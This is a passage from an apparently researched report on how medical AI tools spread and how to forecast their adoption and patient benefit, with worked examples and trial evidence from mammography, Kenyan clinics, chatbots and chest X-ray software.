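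A widely used tool is hard to withdraw. Clinics come to depend on the income, staff get used to the tool, and lawyers may treat it as normal care. It also becomes harder to study, because few clinics without it remain for comparison. Diana Miglioretti, senior author on the 2015 mammography study, wanted stronger evidence "before we start paying for" new technologies. In 2022, Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee drew the same lesson from CAD for newer AI and proposed tying Medicare payment to better patient outcomes.

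CAD strongly supports the reply, because its use didn't fall between 2008 and 2016 even as the negative evidence grew. But it is a poor example of a low-risk tool that skipped review, since it influenced cancer diagnoses and had passed premarket approval. The mistake was to pay for it everywhere based on laboratory studies, without setting a date to check whether the gain had appeared in practice.

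The sepsis model supports both sides of the argument. Public criticism and wide use probably encouraged Epic to improve it, and the new version is much more accurate, but over 100 organisations kept the old one. An inaccurate sepsis alert isn't low-risk either, because a doctor may be reassured when no alert appears.

AI scribes are the strongest case for letting a tool spread before the evidence arrives. Randomised trials followed within about three years of wide adoption, and hospitals could run them because they were still issuing licences in stages. Doctors also see every output, though a detail the scribe left out can be hard to notice at the end of a long clinic. Nobody has yet tested whether hospitals would give up scribes if later trials showed poor results.

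The risk of using a chatbot depends on the question. The same product answers harmless questions about how to prepare for a blood test and risky ones about whether chest pain can wait until Monday. Chatbots would also be hard to withdraw, because no single buyer could remove them from use by refusing to pay.

Germany's provisional listing shows that early use need not be permanent, since 16 unproven apps had left the register by the end of 2025. Removal can be slow, as in the sinCephalea dispute, but a deadline set in advance worked far better than eleven years of negative studies of CAD. Letting a tool spread before the evidence arrives therefore seems defensible when users can see its errors, some clinics still lack it, and payment stops automatically unless results arrive.

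### What drove the spread

Four drivers account for most of the adoption in these cases, and each leaves signs that a forecaster can look for early.

| Driver | Main examples | Who chose the tool | What to check early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | CAD, diabetes programmes | Imaging clinics, employers and health plans | Money left for the buyer after costs |
| Bundling | Epic sepsis model | Hospitals already using Epic | Share of hospitals with the host software |
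| Saved staff time | Scribes, reference tools | Health systems, individual doctors | Share of doctors still using it after three months |
| Consumer demand | General chatbots | Patients | People who return, and the price they pay |

Payment alone isn't enough to make a tool spread. In 2015 Medicare paid about $7 for CAD, much less than the roughly $45 it pays for AI eye screening, which has spread slowly. The smaller payment was a stronger incentive because CAD ran on mammograms that clinics were already taking, so they earned it on every scan with almost no extra work. Eye screening is a new service that needs a camera, a trained operator and a patient who agrees to another test.

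Bundling a tool with record software protects it from competition but makes its survival depend on the software vendor. If Epic replaces a model, the old one can disappear from hundreds of hospitals even if none of them judged it a failure. A start-up's rival tool is probably less likely to be widely used than its accuracy suggests, unless the start-up can get it into the record software too.

Doctors who used DAX Copilot in the Lukac trial felt less burdened even though their time on notes hardly changed, and a hospital worried about resignations may pay for that relief. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026) suggests that heavy users benefit most, so a contract covering every doctor may be harder to renew than one covering only heavy users.

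Nobody has counted the tools that had one of these drivers and still failed, so we can't yet calculate likelihood ratios for the drivers. By mid-2023, liver MRI analysis had had a billing code for about two years, but Wu and colleagues' data included only 2,428 claims for it, far fewer than a forecaster who had studied only CAD would have expected.

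## How to discount a trial or benchmark result for everyday use

A trial measures what a tool did for the people who took part. To estimate how many patients the tool will help in ordinary care, a forecaster can multiply six terms:

Patients helped = eligible patients × share offered the tool × share of those who start × share of those who keep using it × effect per user × transfer factor

The effect per user is how much more likely a good result is with the tool than it would be for the same patients without it. The transfer factor is the fraction of that effect that remains when the patients, staff and equipment differ from those in the study. A factor of 1 means the whole effect remains.

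### An invented example

Suppose a region has 100,000 adults with insomnia, and researchers have tested an app to treat it. The numbers are illustrative. In the trial, everyone assigned to the app started the course and 60% finished it. Recovery was 12 percentage points more common than in the comparison group.

Those 12 points are an average over everyone assigned to the app, including people who gave up. If only the 60% who finished benefited, the effect for them was 12 divided by 0.6, or 20 points. Applying the discount for continued use to 12 instead of 20 would count the dropouts twice, because the trial's average already includes them.

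| Term | In the trial | In everyday use | Reduction | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | | 100,000 | | 100,000 |
| Offered the app | 100% | 20% | 5-fold | 20,000 |
| Start | 100% | 50% | 2-fold | 10,000 |
| Keep using it | 60% | 15% | 4-fold | 1,500 |
| Effect per user | 20 points | 20 points | None | 300 |
| Transfer factor | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25-fold | 240 |

The trial's 12 points, applied to the whole region, would mean 12,000 extra recoveries, 50 times the 240 from the calculation. The share of patients offered the app reduces the total most, followed by continued use. The total would rise to 1,200 if doctors offered the app to every suitable patient, or to 960 if everyday users persisted as well as trial participants did. A perfect transfer factor would raise it only to 300.

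The estimate is rough. If the shares for offering, starting and continuing could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the combined error is a factor of about 3.3 (two to the power of the square root of three). The answer could then be anywhere from about 70 to 800, which is still far below 12,000.

The estimate also depends on the assumption that only finishers benefit. If people who stop early get a quarter of the full benefit, the same trial result implies about 500 extra recoveries. A forecaster should check whether the trial's results are broken down by how much of the course people completed, although people who completed more may have been more likely to recover anyway.

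For software that reads scans, "start" could mean that the software runs on a scan, and "keep using" could mean that the radiologist acts on the result.

The first two shares vary greatly between products. About one in 15 suitable Medicare patients received Heartflow's coronary analysis in the claims data up to 2022, so an offer rate of 20% isn't especially pessimistic. Patients filled 60% of Pear's prescriptions in its better quarter, while German patients redeemed 82% of their activation codes for prescribable apps.

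### Continued use outside trials

The best measurement of the gap in continued use between trials and everyday life is now seven years old. *Is there a trial bias impacting user engagement with unguided e-mental health* (Baumel, Edan and Kane, 2019) compared the use of the same unguided mental health programmes, which users work through without a therapist, in published studies and in everyday life.

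The search began with 293 apps and 62 web programmes. It ended with 13 studies of seven apps and three web programmes, according to a summary of the work by Baumel and colleagues. A web analytics company supplied the figures for everyday use, such as minutes per day and visits per month.

In the 11 comparisons where researchers had recruited the participants and assessed them before and after, the median rate of use was 4.06 times as high as in everyday life. The other three comparisons came from papers about ordinary users, with no trial procedures, and their ratios were 0.84, 1.05 and 1.27. These three help check the analytics data, because a fault in the data would probably have produced a large gap there too.

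The ratio of four is a reasonable starting point for an unguided mental health app, but the ratios varied widely, so the right figure could easily be two for one programme and six for another. Dividing a completion rate by four, as in the invented example, is only a rough substitute, because the ratios measure the amount of use, not the share of people who finish a course. Baumel and colleagues also left out studies that paid people to use the programme or had staff remind them, so a trial with frequent reminders may need a larger discount.

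We can't tell how much of the gap comes from the trial procedures and how much from the volunteers. People who answer a recruitment advert and sit through an interview are probably more motivated than people who just download an app. A maker can copy the trial's phone calls and reminders after launch, but it can't select its customers the way a trial selects volunteers.

More recent reviews suggest that many people still stop using apps partway through trials. *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps*, a 2025 meta-analysis, reports that up to 60% of trial participants don't complete all the modules and up to 70% disengage within a few weeks, and it describes the problem as worse in everyday settings. Therapy chatbots do somewhat better, with trial completion rates of roughly 50% to 85%, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation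 Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (2025). Everyday figures are harder to find. *Beyond the Trial* (Fleming, Bavin and colleagues, 2018) noted that researchers seldom report them.

Readers should also check what a "retention rate" refers to. In *Digital Mental Health Interventions for Young People Aged 16-25 Years* (2025), studies that gave participants an incentive retained 73% of them on average, compared with 65% in studies without one. Both figures are the share of participants who completed the study, and someone can fill in the last questionnaire without having opened the app for weeks.

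*Engagement and attrition in digital mental health* (2025) points out that some people stop because the treatment has worked. "Keep using" should therefore mean reaching the amount of treatment that seemed to matter in the trial, such as four of six sessions, rather than still opening the app after a year.

Differences between trial participants and everyday users can also reduce the transfer factor. According to *Real-World User Demographics of Three Web-Based Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2023), the few studies on the subject suggest that the two groups may differ in important ways, which might explain why some programmes worked less well after release. Nobody seems to have turned this into a number that a forecaster could apply to other apps, so the 0.8 in the example is a guess.

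### Accuracy at other hospitals

The transfer factor is easier to measure for diagnostic software, because researchers can run the same program on scans from another hospital. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of 86 deep-learning algorithms, 81% of which were less accurate on outside data. For nearly a quarter of the algorithms, the AUROC score dropped by at least 0.10, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5.

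Their own review covered newer work, published from 2022 to mid-2025, and found a smaller loss, with a median fall in AUC of about 0.03. This may reflect progress, but only six studies qualified, and only four gave an AUC for both settings. Teams that expect their model to do badly elsewhere may also be less likely to publish the test.

Guessing has an AUC of 0.50, so an algorithm whose AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.87 has lost about 8% of its advantage over guessing, and one that falls to 0.80 has lost a quarter. As a rough rule, this suggests a transfer factor for accuracy of typically around 0.9, with a serious chance of 0.75 or less. The Epic sepsis model lost at least half of its advantage in the Michigan test.

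The AUC can hide a rise in false alarms. In one study in the review, a program that looks for broken necks on CT scans caught 85% of fractures in the original test and 86% in a group of older trauma patients, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%.

Among 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have a fracture, the program would find about 17 of the fractures in either setting. It would also raise 59 false alarms at the original specificity and 294 at the lower one. Staff who get 17 false alarms for every fracture it finds will probably start to ignore the alarms, which reduces the "keep using" term. The outside test had only 50 patients without fractures, so the true specificity could be well above or below 70%.

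Google's eye-screening system performed at the level of specialists on stored photographs. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes how nurses used it at 11 clinics in Thailand. The system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs there as too poor to grade, partly because nurses often had to take them in rooms that weren't dark enough. Slow internet connections kept patients waiting, and some faced a trip to a specialist only because the system had rejected their photograph.

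That result dates from 2018 and 2019, and later evidence is more favourable. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) followed about 7,600 Thai patients. The system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases and correctly cleared 95% of the other patients, so its accuracy carried over fairly well to live screening. The early trouble was mostly in getting a usable photograph into the system, which no test on stored images could have measured.

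*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study of Google's mammography system in the British health service, shows why a local check is still necessary. The study first tested the system on 115,973 old mammograms. The system caught 54% of the cancers and the first human reader caught 44%. Both figures look low because the researchers counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. They then ran the system on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the team had to reset the threshold for calling a mammogram suspicious. A hospital that had switched the system on without resetting the threshold would have had a different balance of missed cancers and false alarms than the test on old mammograms showed.

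### Benchmarks and people who use chatbots

A benchmark score is further from everyday use than any of these accuracy tests because it leaves out the person asking the question. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference that person makes. The team, led from the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 British adults online between August and October 2024.

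Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right action for each scenario, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants read up to two scenarios as though they were the patient, then chose an action and named the conditions they had considered.

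Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally used at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Each group gave 600 answers.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
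| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Compared with the control group | Worse | No significant difference |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a chatbot, which puts the control group's success rate at a little under half.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, down from about 95% when they had the whole scenario. People often left things out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants then named a relevant condition in their final answers only about half as often as the models had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and participants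 weren't good at picking the right ones.

So the second loss was larger than the first. Asking better questions would fix only part of the problem, because the model would still have to make its best answer stand out. The model was also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, it told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

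Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also replaced the participants with a second language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores on a scenario didn't predict how real people would do on it.

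The 94.9% figure therefore doesn't belong in any of the six terms of the calculation. The effect per user must be measured against what people would have done otherwise, and here the difference was zero for choosing an action and negative for naming the condition.

The study's own results are also hard to apply to everyday use. The participants weren't ill, and they earned £2.25 for taking part. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to think clearly. The models are also more than two years old. Current ones have more medical knowledge and may be better at getting users to mention symptoms they left out. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on benchmarks but were unsure whether the people using them would do better too. The 2024 figures therefore shouldn't serve as an estimate for a chatbot of late 2026, and only another test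 with human users can replace them, not a higher exam score.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) ran in the United States from November 2025 to May 2026. It tested two structured AI agents for appointment preparation against a chatbot with minimal instructions. Every participant had some form of AI, so the comparison can't show whether patients were better off than they would have been without it.

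### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has gone further than most organisations in testing a language model on real patients. Its tool, AI Consult, runs in the background of the medical record and checks the clinician's notes, diagnosis and treatment. Green means no concerns, yellow means advice the clinician can ignore, and red means a warning the clinician has to acknowledge. The clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who train for three or four years and see every kind of patient.

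Clinicians had to press a button to call up an early version of Penda's AI decision-support tool, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The later version started automatically. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the later version in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, which covered 39,849 visits in early 2025, after Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and helped to analyse it.

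Independent doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about 55 per 1,000 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 72 per 1,000) in the group with AI Consult. But the raters saw only the written record, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When Penda phoned patients about eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

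The gains also took work. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many serious problems uncorrected as those without it. Penda then appointed champions at each clinic, coached people individually and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. A clinic that installs the same software without that effort should expect smaller gains.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether fewer errors meant healthier patients. Their randomised trial ran at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025 and involved 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

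Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times those in the control group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group. A result that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence, even when the adjustment is sensible.

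The adjusted estimate corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. Even a perfect tool could have prevented only about 20 failures per 1,000, because so few treatments failed. In the earlier study, by contrast, AI Consult seemed to prevent 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. Most of the errors that doctors spot in a patient's record evidently don't make the patient worse within two weeks. Some, such as a missed diagnosis of high blood pressure, may matter later, but the trial found no improvement in diagnosing that.

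Bad advice also seems to have had little immediate effect. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that 7.8% of visits in a safety evaluation at sixteen Kenyan clinics produced a harmful recommendation. Clinicians at least partly followed the recommendation in 59% of those cases, or about 46 of every 1,000 visits, and follow-up found no harm to patients. Anyone who finds this reassuring about safety cannot consistently assume that preventing errors must have made patients healthier.

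Clinicians also underused the tool in the trial. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. The trial's result already reflects this limited use, so a forecaster shouldn't discount it again for that reason. The same is true of any trial that compares everyone who had access with everyone who didn't, as long as use will be about the same elsewhere.

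Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, which seems right, but it might still be worth having. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, so if the estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients were correct, each failure avoided would cost about $8 in model fees. Installing the software and supporting the staff would add to that. Antibiotic spending was 15 cents lower per patient with AI.

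Penda already had audits and good records, so the tool had less room to improve care there than at an ordinary rural clinic. But a rural clinic may lack the records the tool needs. Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, so a better model might do more, though the rate of treatment failure it could reduce is already low.

### Mammography results that carried over

AI for breast screening has kept its effect outside the laboratory much better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The software sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones.

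| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, share of all cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, are often more aggressive, so their rate is closer to a health outcome than the detection rate is. They were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI wasn't more than 20% worse, and it did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% as an established reduction, which the confidence interval doesn't support.

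According to ecancer, radiologists with AI found 338 cancers at screening and those without it found 262, a difference of 76. If all 76 would otherwise have appeared before the next screening, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers. It had 11 fewer (82 against 93). Some of the rest would probably have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have caused any harm. Chance will also have affected both counts. The trial is therefore strong evidence that AI finds more cancers without more false alarms, and weaker evidence that women live longer or need less treatment. AI also cut the reading work by 44%, which is useful in itself where radiologists are scarce.

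The comparison with routine use comes from PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women at 12 sites in Germany's national screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Vara, which makes the software, was among the institutions behind the paper. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They also called back slightly fewer women for further tests when they used AI.

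Radiologists chose for each examination whether to open it in the AI viewer, so the women were not assigned to groups at random. At least one of the two radiologists used the viewer for 56% of the women. Some used it for mammograms that the software had already tagged as normal, then switched to their old program for the difficult ones, partly because the AI viewer could not at first zoom all four images together. The control group therefore contained more of the suspicious cases, and the raw detection rates were closer together (6.4 and 6.0).

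Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to cases that had a similar chance of landing in either group. Their checks support the correction. The same analysis of a made-up treatment that should have had no effect showed a difference of only 0.8%. The result is still less reliable than one from a randomised trial. About 60% of the extra cancers, which numbered one per 1,000, were DCIS, or abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. Some cases of DCIS would never become dangerous.

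The results still agree well across countries. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in Sweden and 1.0 more in Germany. In Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false positives fell from 2.4% to 1.6%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025). The relative gain was 29% in Sweden and 17.6% in Germany, so treating Sweden as the trial and Germany as everyday use gives a transfer factor of about 0.6. That is probably too pessimistic, because the programmes were different, only one of the two radiologists used the AI in most German cases, and the German interval is wide enough to include the Swedish figure.

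Several features made this transfer likely, and a forecaster can look for them in other products. The most important is that researchers tested the software inside working screening programmes, with the programmes' own radiologists, scanners and patients. Many of the problems that usually appear after a trial could therefore have appeared during it.

The women also didn't have to do anything beyond having their usual mammogram. The software ran on it whether or not they were motivated, so two of the terms that sharply lowered the insomnia app's total hardly applied. The remaining concern was the radiologists' behaviour, which a missing zoom button was enough to change.

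European programmes had a second reader whose work the software could partly replace, so they had a reason to use it even if the gain in detection turned out small. Most American clinics have no second reader, so the Swedish figures need a larger discount there. The trial also used one type of mammography machine, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists.

Finally, these programmes record which women later develop cancer. A hospital that buys a chest X-ray tool usually has no such record, so it may not notice if the tool stops working well.

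### What each kind of study measures

This table shows which terms a study supplies and which a forecaster must estimate from other sources. The number of eligible patients nearly always has to come from separate population data.

| Study type | Example | Terms it measures | Main terms left to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam benchmark | MedQA | None | All of them |
| External validation on stored data | Studies reviewed by Suleman and colleagues | Transfer, for accuracy only | Offer, use and effect on patients |
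| Written cases with human users | Bean and colleagues | Effect on decisions | Offer, continued use, transfer to real illness |
| Trial with recruited patients | Pear's insomnia trials | Effect per user | Offer, start, everyday use, transfer |
| Everyday usage data | Baumel and colleagues | Continued use | Offer, effect, transfer |
| Observational study of a routine service | Eisemann and colleagues | Use by staff; effect and transfer, if the adjustment is right | Offer at other sites |
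| Randomised trial in routine care | Agweyu and colleagues; Gommers and colleagues | Use, effect and transfer combined, for that service | Offer at other sites, transfer to different services |

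## How to turn the record into a forecast

Estimating how many patients a tool would help is only part of a forecast. The forecaster also needs the chance that the tool stays on sale, finds buyers and gets used. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Name one of the five outcomes, a threshold and a date.
2. Choose a reference class, which is a group of past tools similar enough to compare.
3. Start from the base rate of that class.
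4. Update on the tool's evidence, using a likelihood ratio if one exists.
5. Adjust for the payer, the buyer, the fit with existing work and the maker's cash.
6. Write down what would change the forecast, and by how much.
7. Score the forecast when the date arrives.

A hypothetical program marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays. In December 2026 it has a 510(k) clearance and two published papers, both reporting tests on stored images. Three American hospitals are trying it for free. It has no billing code, and its maker has enough cash for 20 months.

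### Outcome, threshold and date

Nobody can score a forecast that the program will "succeed". These four outcomes can be scored, each on 1 October 2029, about 34 months away:

- Listing: a hospital can still buy the program, under any name or owner.
- Payment: at least ten hospitals pay for it.
- Use: at five or more of those hospitals, radiologists open its results for at least half of the eligible X-rays.
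- Benefit: a controlled study of the program has shown that patients' health improved.

Whether a forecast is right can depend on the date it is checked. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, report that 24 of the 66 English hospital trusts in the chest-imaging programme were using the software in November 2024, and 43 in June 2025. A forecast that most trusts would be using it would have been wrong in November but right seven months later.

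### The chance of staying listed

The European radiology cohort is a better reference class than the FDA's list. It consists of analysis software that isn't tied to one make of scanner, and 85 of the 100 products remained after about 34 months. The FDA's list is a poor reference class because scanners from large manufacturers fill much of it and nobody has tracked withdrawals.

Those products are an imperfect match because they were sold in Europe during an unusual period. Antonissen and colleagues count 44 new products entering the European market in 2020, 24 in 2021 and four in 2022. They suggest that investors had lost interest and that stricter European rules had made certification slower and more expensive. Scarce money would have hurt the products in the cohort, while fewer new rivals would have helped them. There is no obvious reason to adjust the base rate up or down, so the forecast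 starts at 85%.

Converting that to odds and applying the likelihood ratio of about 1.9 for having papers raises the forecast to about 92%.

That forecast is less precise than it looks. The 95% interval for the ratio ran from about 0.7 to 5.5, which would put the forecast anywhere from 80% to 97%. The base rate is also uncertain, because 85 survivors out of 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 77% to 91%.

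A narrower comparison gives a slightly lower figure. In 2020, 18 of the 100 products had one to three papers, like the imagined program. The percentages that Antonissen and colleagues give for the survivors imply that 16 of those 18 remained, which is 89% and a ratio of 1.4. The data are too limited to distinguish 89% from 92%, so 90% is a reasonable forecast.

The adjustments in step 5 should cover only how the program differs from a typical program in its class. Many makers in the cohort were probably also small and short of cash, and the 85% already reflects their failures. This maker has to raise money or find a buyer before October 2029. That deadline matters a great deal for its solvency but less for listing, because a product can survive its maker's failure, as Pear's three products did. The forecast for listing therefore stays at 90%.

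### Payment, use and benefit

The other three forecasts come from multiplying conditional probabilities. Each one is the chance of an outcome if the previous outcome happens.

| Outcome by October 2029 | Chance if the previous outcome happens | Overall chance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | 90% | 90% | Mostly data |
| Payment | 30% | 27% | Judgement, starting from English tenders |
| Use | 50% | 14% | Judgement, within a wide published range |
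| Benefit shown | 5% | 0.7% | Judgement, informed by the rarity of trials |

The 30% estimate for payment starts from the English program. In the ten networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied, two of the 16 suppliers that bid won contracts (12.5%). The estimate for the imagined program is higher because American hospitals can buy separately, the threshold of ten is low, and three hospitals already know the product. Ramsay and colleagues found that some clinicians preferred a supplier they had worked with before. But a hospital without a billing code has to pay from its own budget, and it may hesitate to sign with a company that could run out of money. Another forecaster could defend 15% or 50%.

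The 50% for use is also a judgement. *Determining the predictors of innovation implementation in healthcare* (Jacobs, Weiner and colleagues, 2015) cites estimates that 30% to 90% of attempts to introduce complex innovations in healthcare organisations fail, depending on how much the organisation has to change, so 10% to 70% succeed. A chest X-ray program belongs towards the upper end because patients don't have to do anything new, but it could fit poorly with radiologists' work. In England, staff were supposed to look at the software's result only after finishing their own reading, and a busy radiologist can easily skip a result that arrives after the decision.

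The main obstacle to showing that a tool has a benefit is getting somebody to run a suitable study. Only three of 1,059 cleared radiology devices had any registered trial. A program that several hospitals use heavily is more likely to get a trial, so the 5% forecast is higher than one based on that record alone.

Even a large trial may find no benefit. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of software that moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the radiologist's queue. The trial covered about 93,000 X-rays requested by British family doctors. It ran at five NHS trusts, according to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led it.

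When AI software prioritized chest X-rays, the median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. But the 558 patients with lung cancer were not diagnosed significantly sooner, and their cancers were at similar stages with and without the software. ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026) reports that the wait for a CT scan didn't change. The median time from X-ray to diagnosis was 44 days with the software, so saving 13 hours on the report could have brought diagnosis forward by about half a day at most, unless the hospitals also shortened the later waits.

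Woznitza and colleagues advise against using AI to reorder the queue for these patients. Their trial tested only the order of reading, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from marking suspicious areas, as the imagined program does. The software and the radiologists' reports disagreed on 30% of the X-rays, and expert reviewers found something that needed action in about a quarter of those cases. Better detection might help some patients, although the radiologist may already have reported some of those findings.

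The 0.7% is the chance that a study will have *shown* a benefit by the date. The chance that the program helps someone is higher, because most tools never get a proper test. A hospital deciding whether to buy should estimate the likely number of patients helped instead.

The contrast between listing and benefit doesn't depend on the exact guesses. With generous values for the last three steps (50%, 70% and 15%), the chance of a demonstrated benefit is still just under 5%. With pessimistic ones (15%, 30% and 2%), it is below 0.1%.

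Multiplying works here because each outcome, by definition, requires the one before it. If free use counted, the forecaster would have to add the chance that radiologists use the program heavily at hospitals that don't pay.

### The same forecast with a billing code

Suppose the program already had a billing code, at a rate that left hospitals some money after the licence fee. Payment would be easier to justify, so the conditional chance of payment might rise from 30% to 50%. A larger increase would be hard to defend, because six of the 16 AI procedures with codes in Wu and colleagues' claims data had four claims or fewer. The chance of use might rise from 50% to 60%, since the hospital is paid only when it runs the software.

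| Outcome | Without a code | With a code |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | 90% | 90% |
| Payment | 27% | 45% |
| Use | 14% | 27% |
| Benefit shown | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The payment code doubles the chance that the software is used but has little effect on anything a patient would notice. It covers the cost of running the software and doesn't directly lead to a trial.

The original 30% is for a program with no code *today*, so it should already include the chance that a code arrives before 2029. If that chance is 20%, and payment is 50% likely with a code and 25% likely without one, the overall chance of payment is 30% (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 25). A forecaster who thinks 25% is too high for a program that never gets a code should lower the 30% as well.

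Payment can also move in the opposite direction to the evidence. In June 2026, less than three months after the LungIMPACT results, the British government announced £20 million to put AI chest X-ray tools in every English NHS trust by 2029, according to Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026). Digital Watch's *UK deepens AI adoption in healthcare with new NHS funding* reports that about half of the trusts were already using such tools. Cutting a forecast of NHS spending on these tools because of the trial would have made it less accurate. But the suppliers already installed have an advantage, so a newcomer may not get the money.

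Step 6 means writing such possibilities down in advance, with numbers. For the imagined program, the list might be:

- If two of the three trial hospitals sign paid contracts by the end of 2027, raise the conditional chance of payment to 60%.
- If none of them has signed by then, lower it to 10%.
- If a randomised trial with a patient outcome starts by mid-2027, raise the conditional chance of benefit to 15%.
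- If the maker has less than six months' cash and no new investor, lower the chance of listing to 80%.

These numbers are guesses too. Their main use is to stop the forecaster from explaining away bad news when it comes.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose that in October 2029 the program is still on sale but only four hospitals pay for it:

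- Listing, forecast at 90%: (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01
- Payment, forecast at 27%: (0.27 − 0)² = 0.07

The average is 0.04. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

A fair test of skill compares a forecaster's score with that of someone who knows only the base rate, because a low score may just mean the questions were easy. In the radiology cohort, forecasting 85% for every product would have scored 0.1275. Forecasting 92% for products with papers and 81% for those without would have scored 0.125, which is only 2% better, even though the percentages came from the same data. When most products survive anyway, even a likelihood ratio of 1.9 changes few forecasts by much.

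Each outcome needs its own average score. Otherwise, a forecaster can hide poor forecasts about payment among many easy ones about listing. A single result is also very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since one in ten forecasts made at 90% *should* fail. It takes dozens of forecasts to tell whether the events someone rates at 90% happen about 90% of the time.

### Perfect records in small classes

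Small classes often seem to justify a forecast of 100%, but that forecast gets the worst possible score, 1, if the tool fails. All 14 DiGA that had proof of benefit when they entered the German register were still there at the end of 2025, but a forecast for the next one should still be below 100%.

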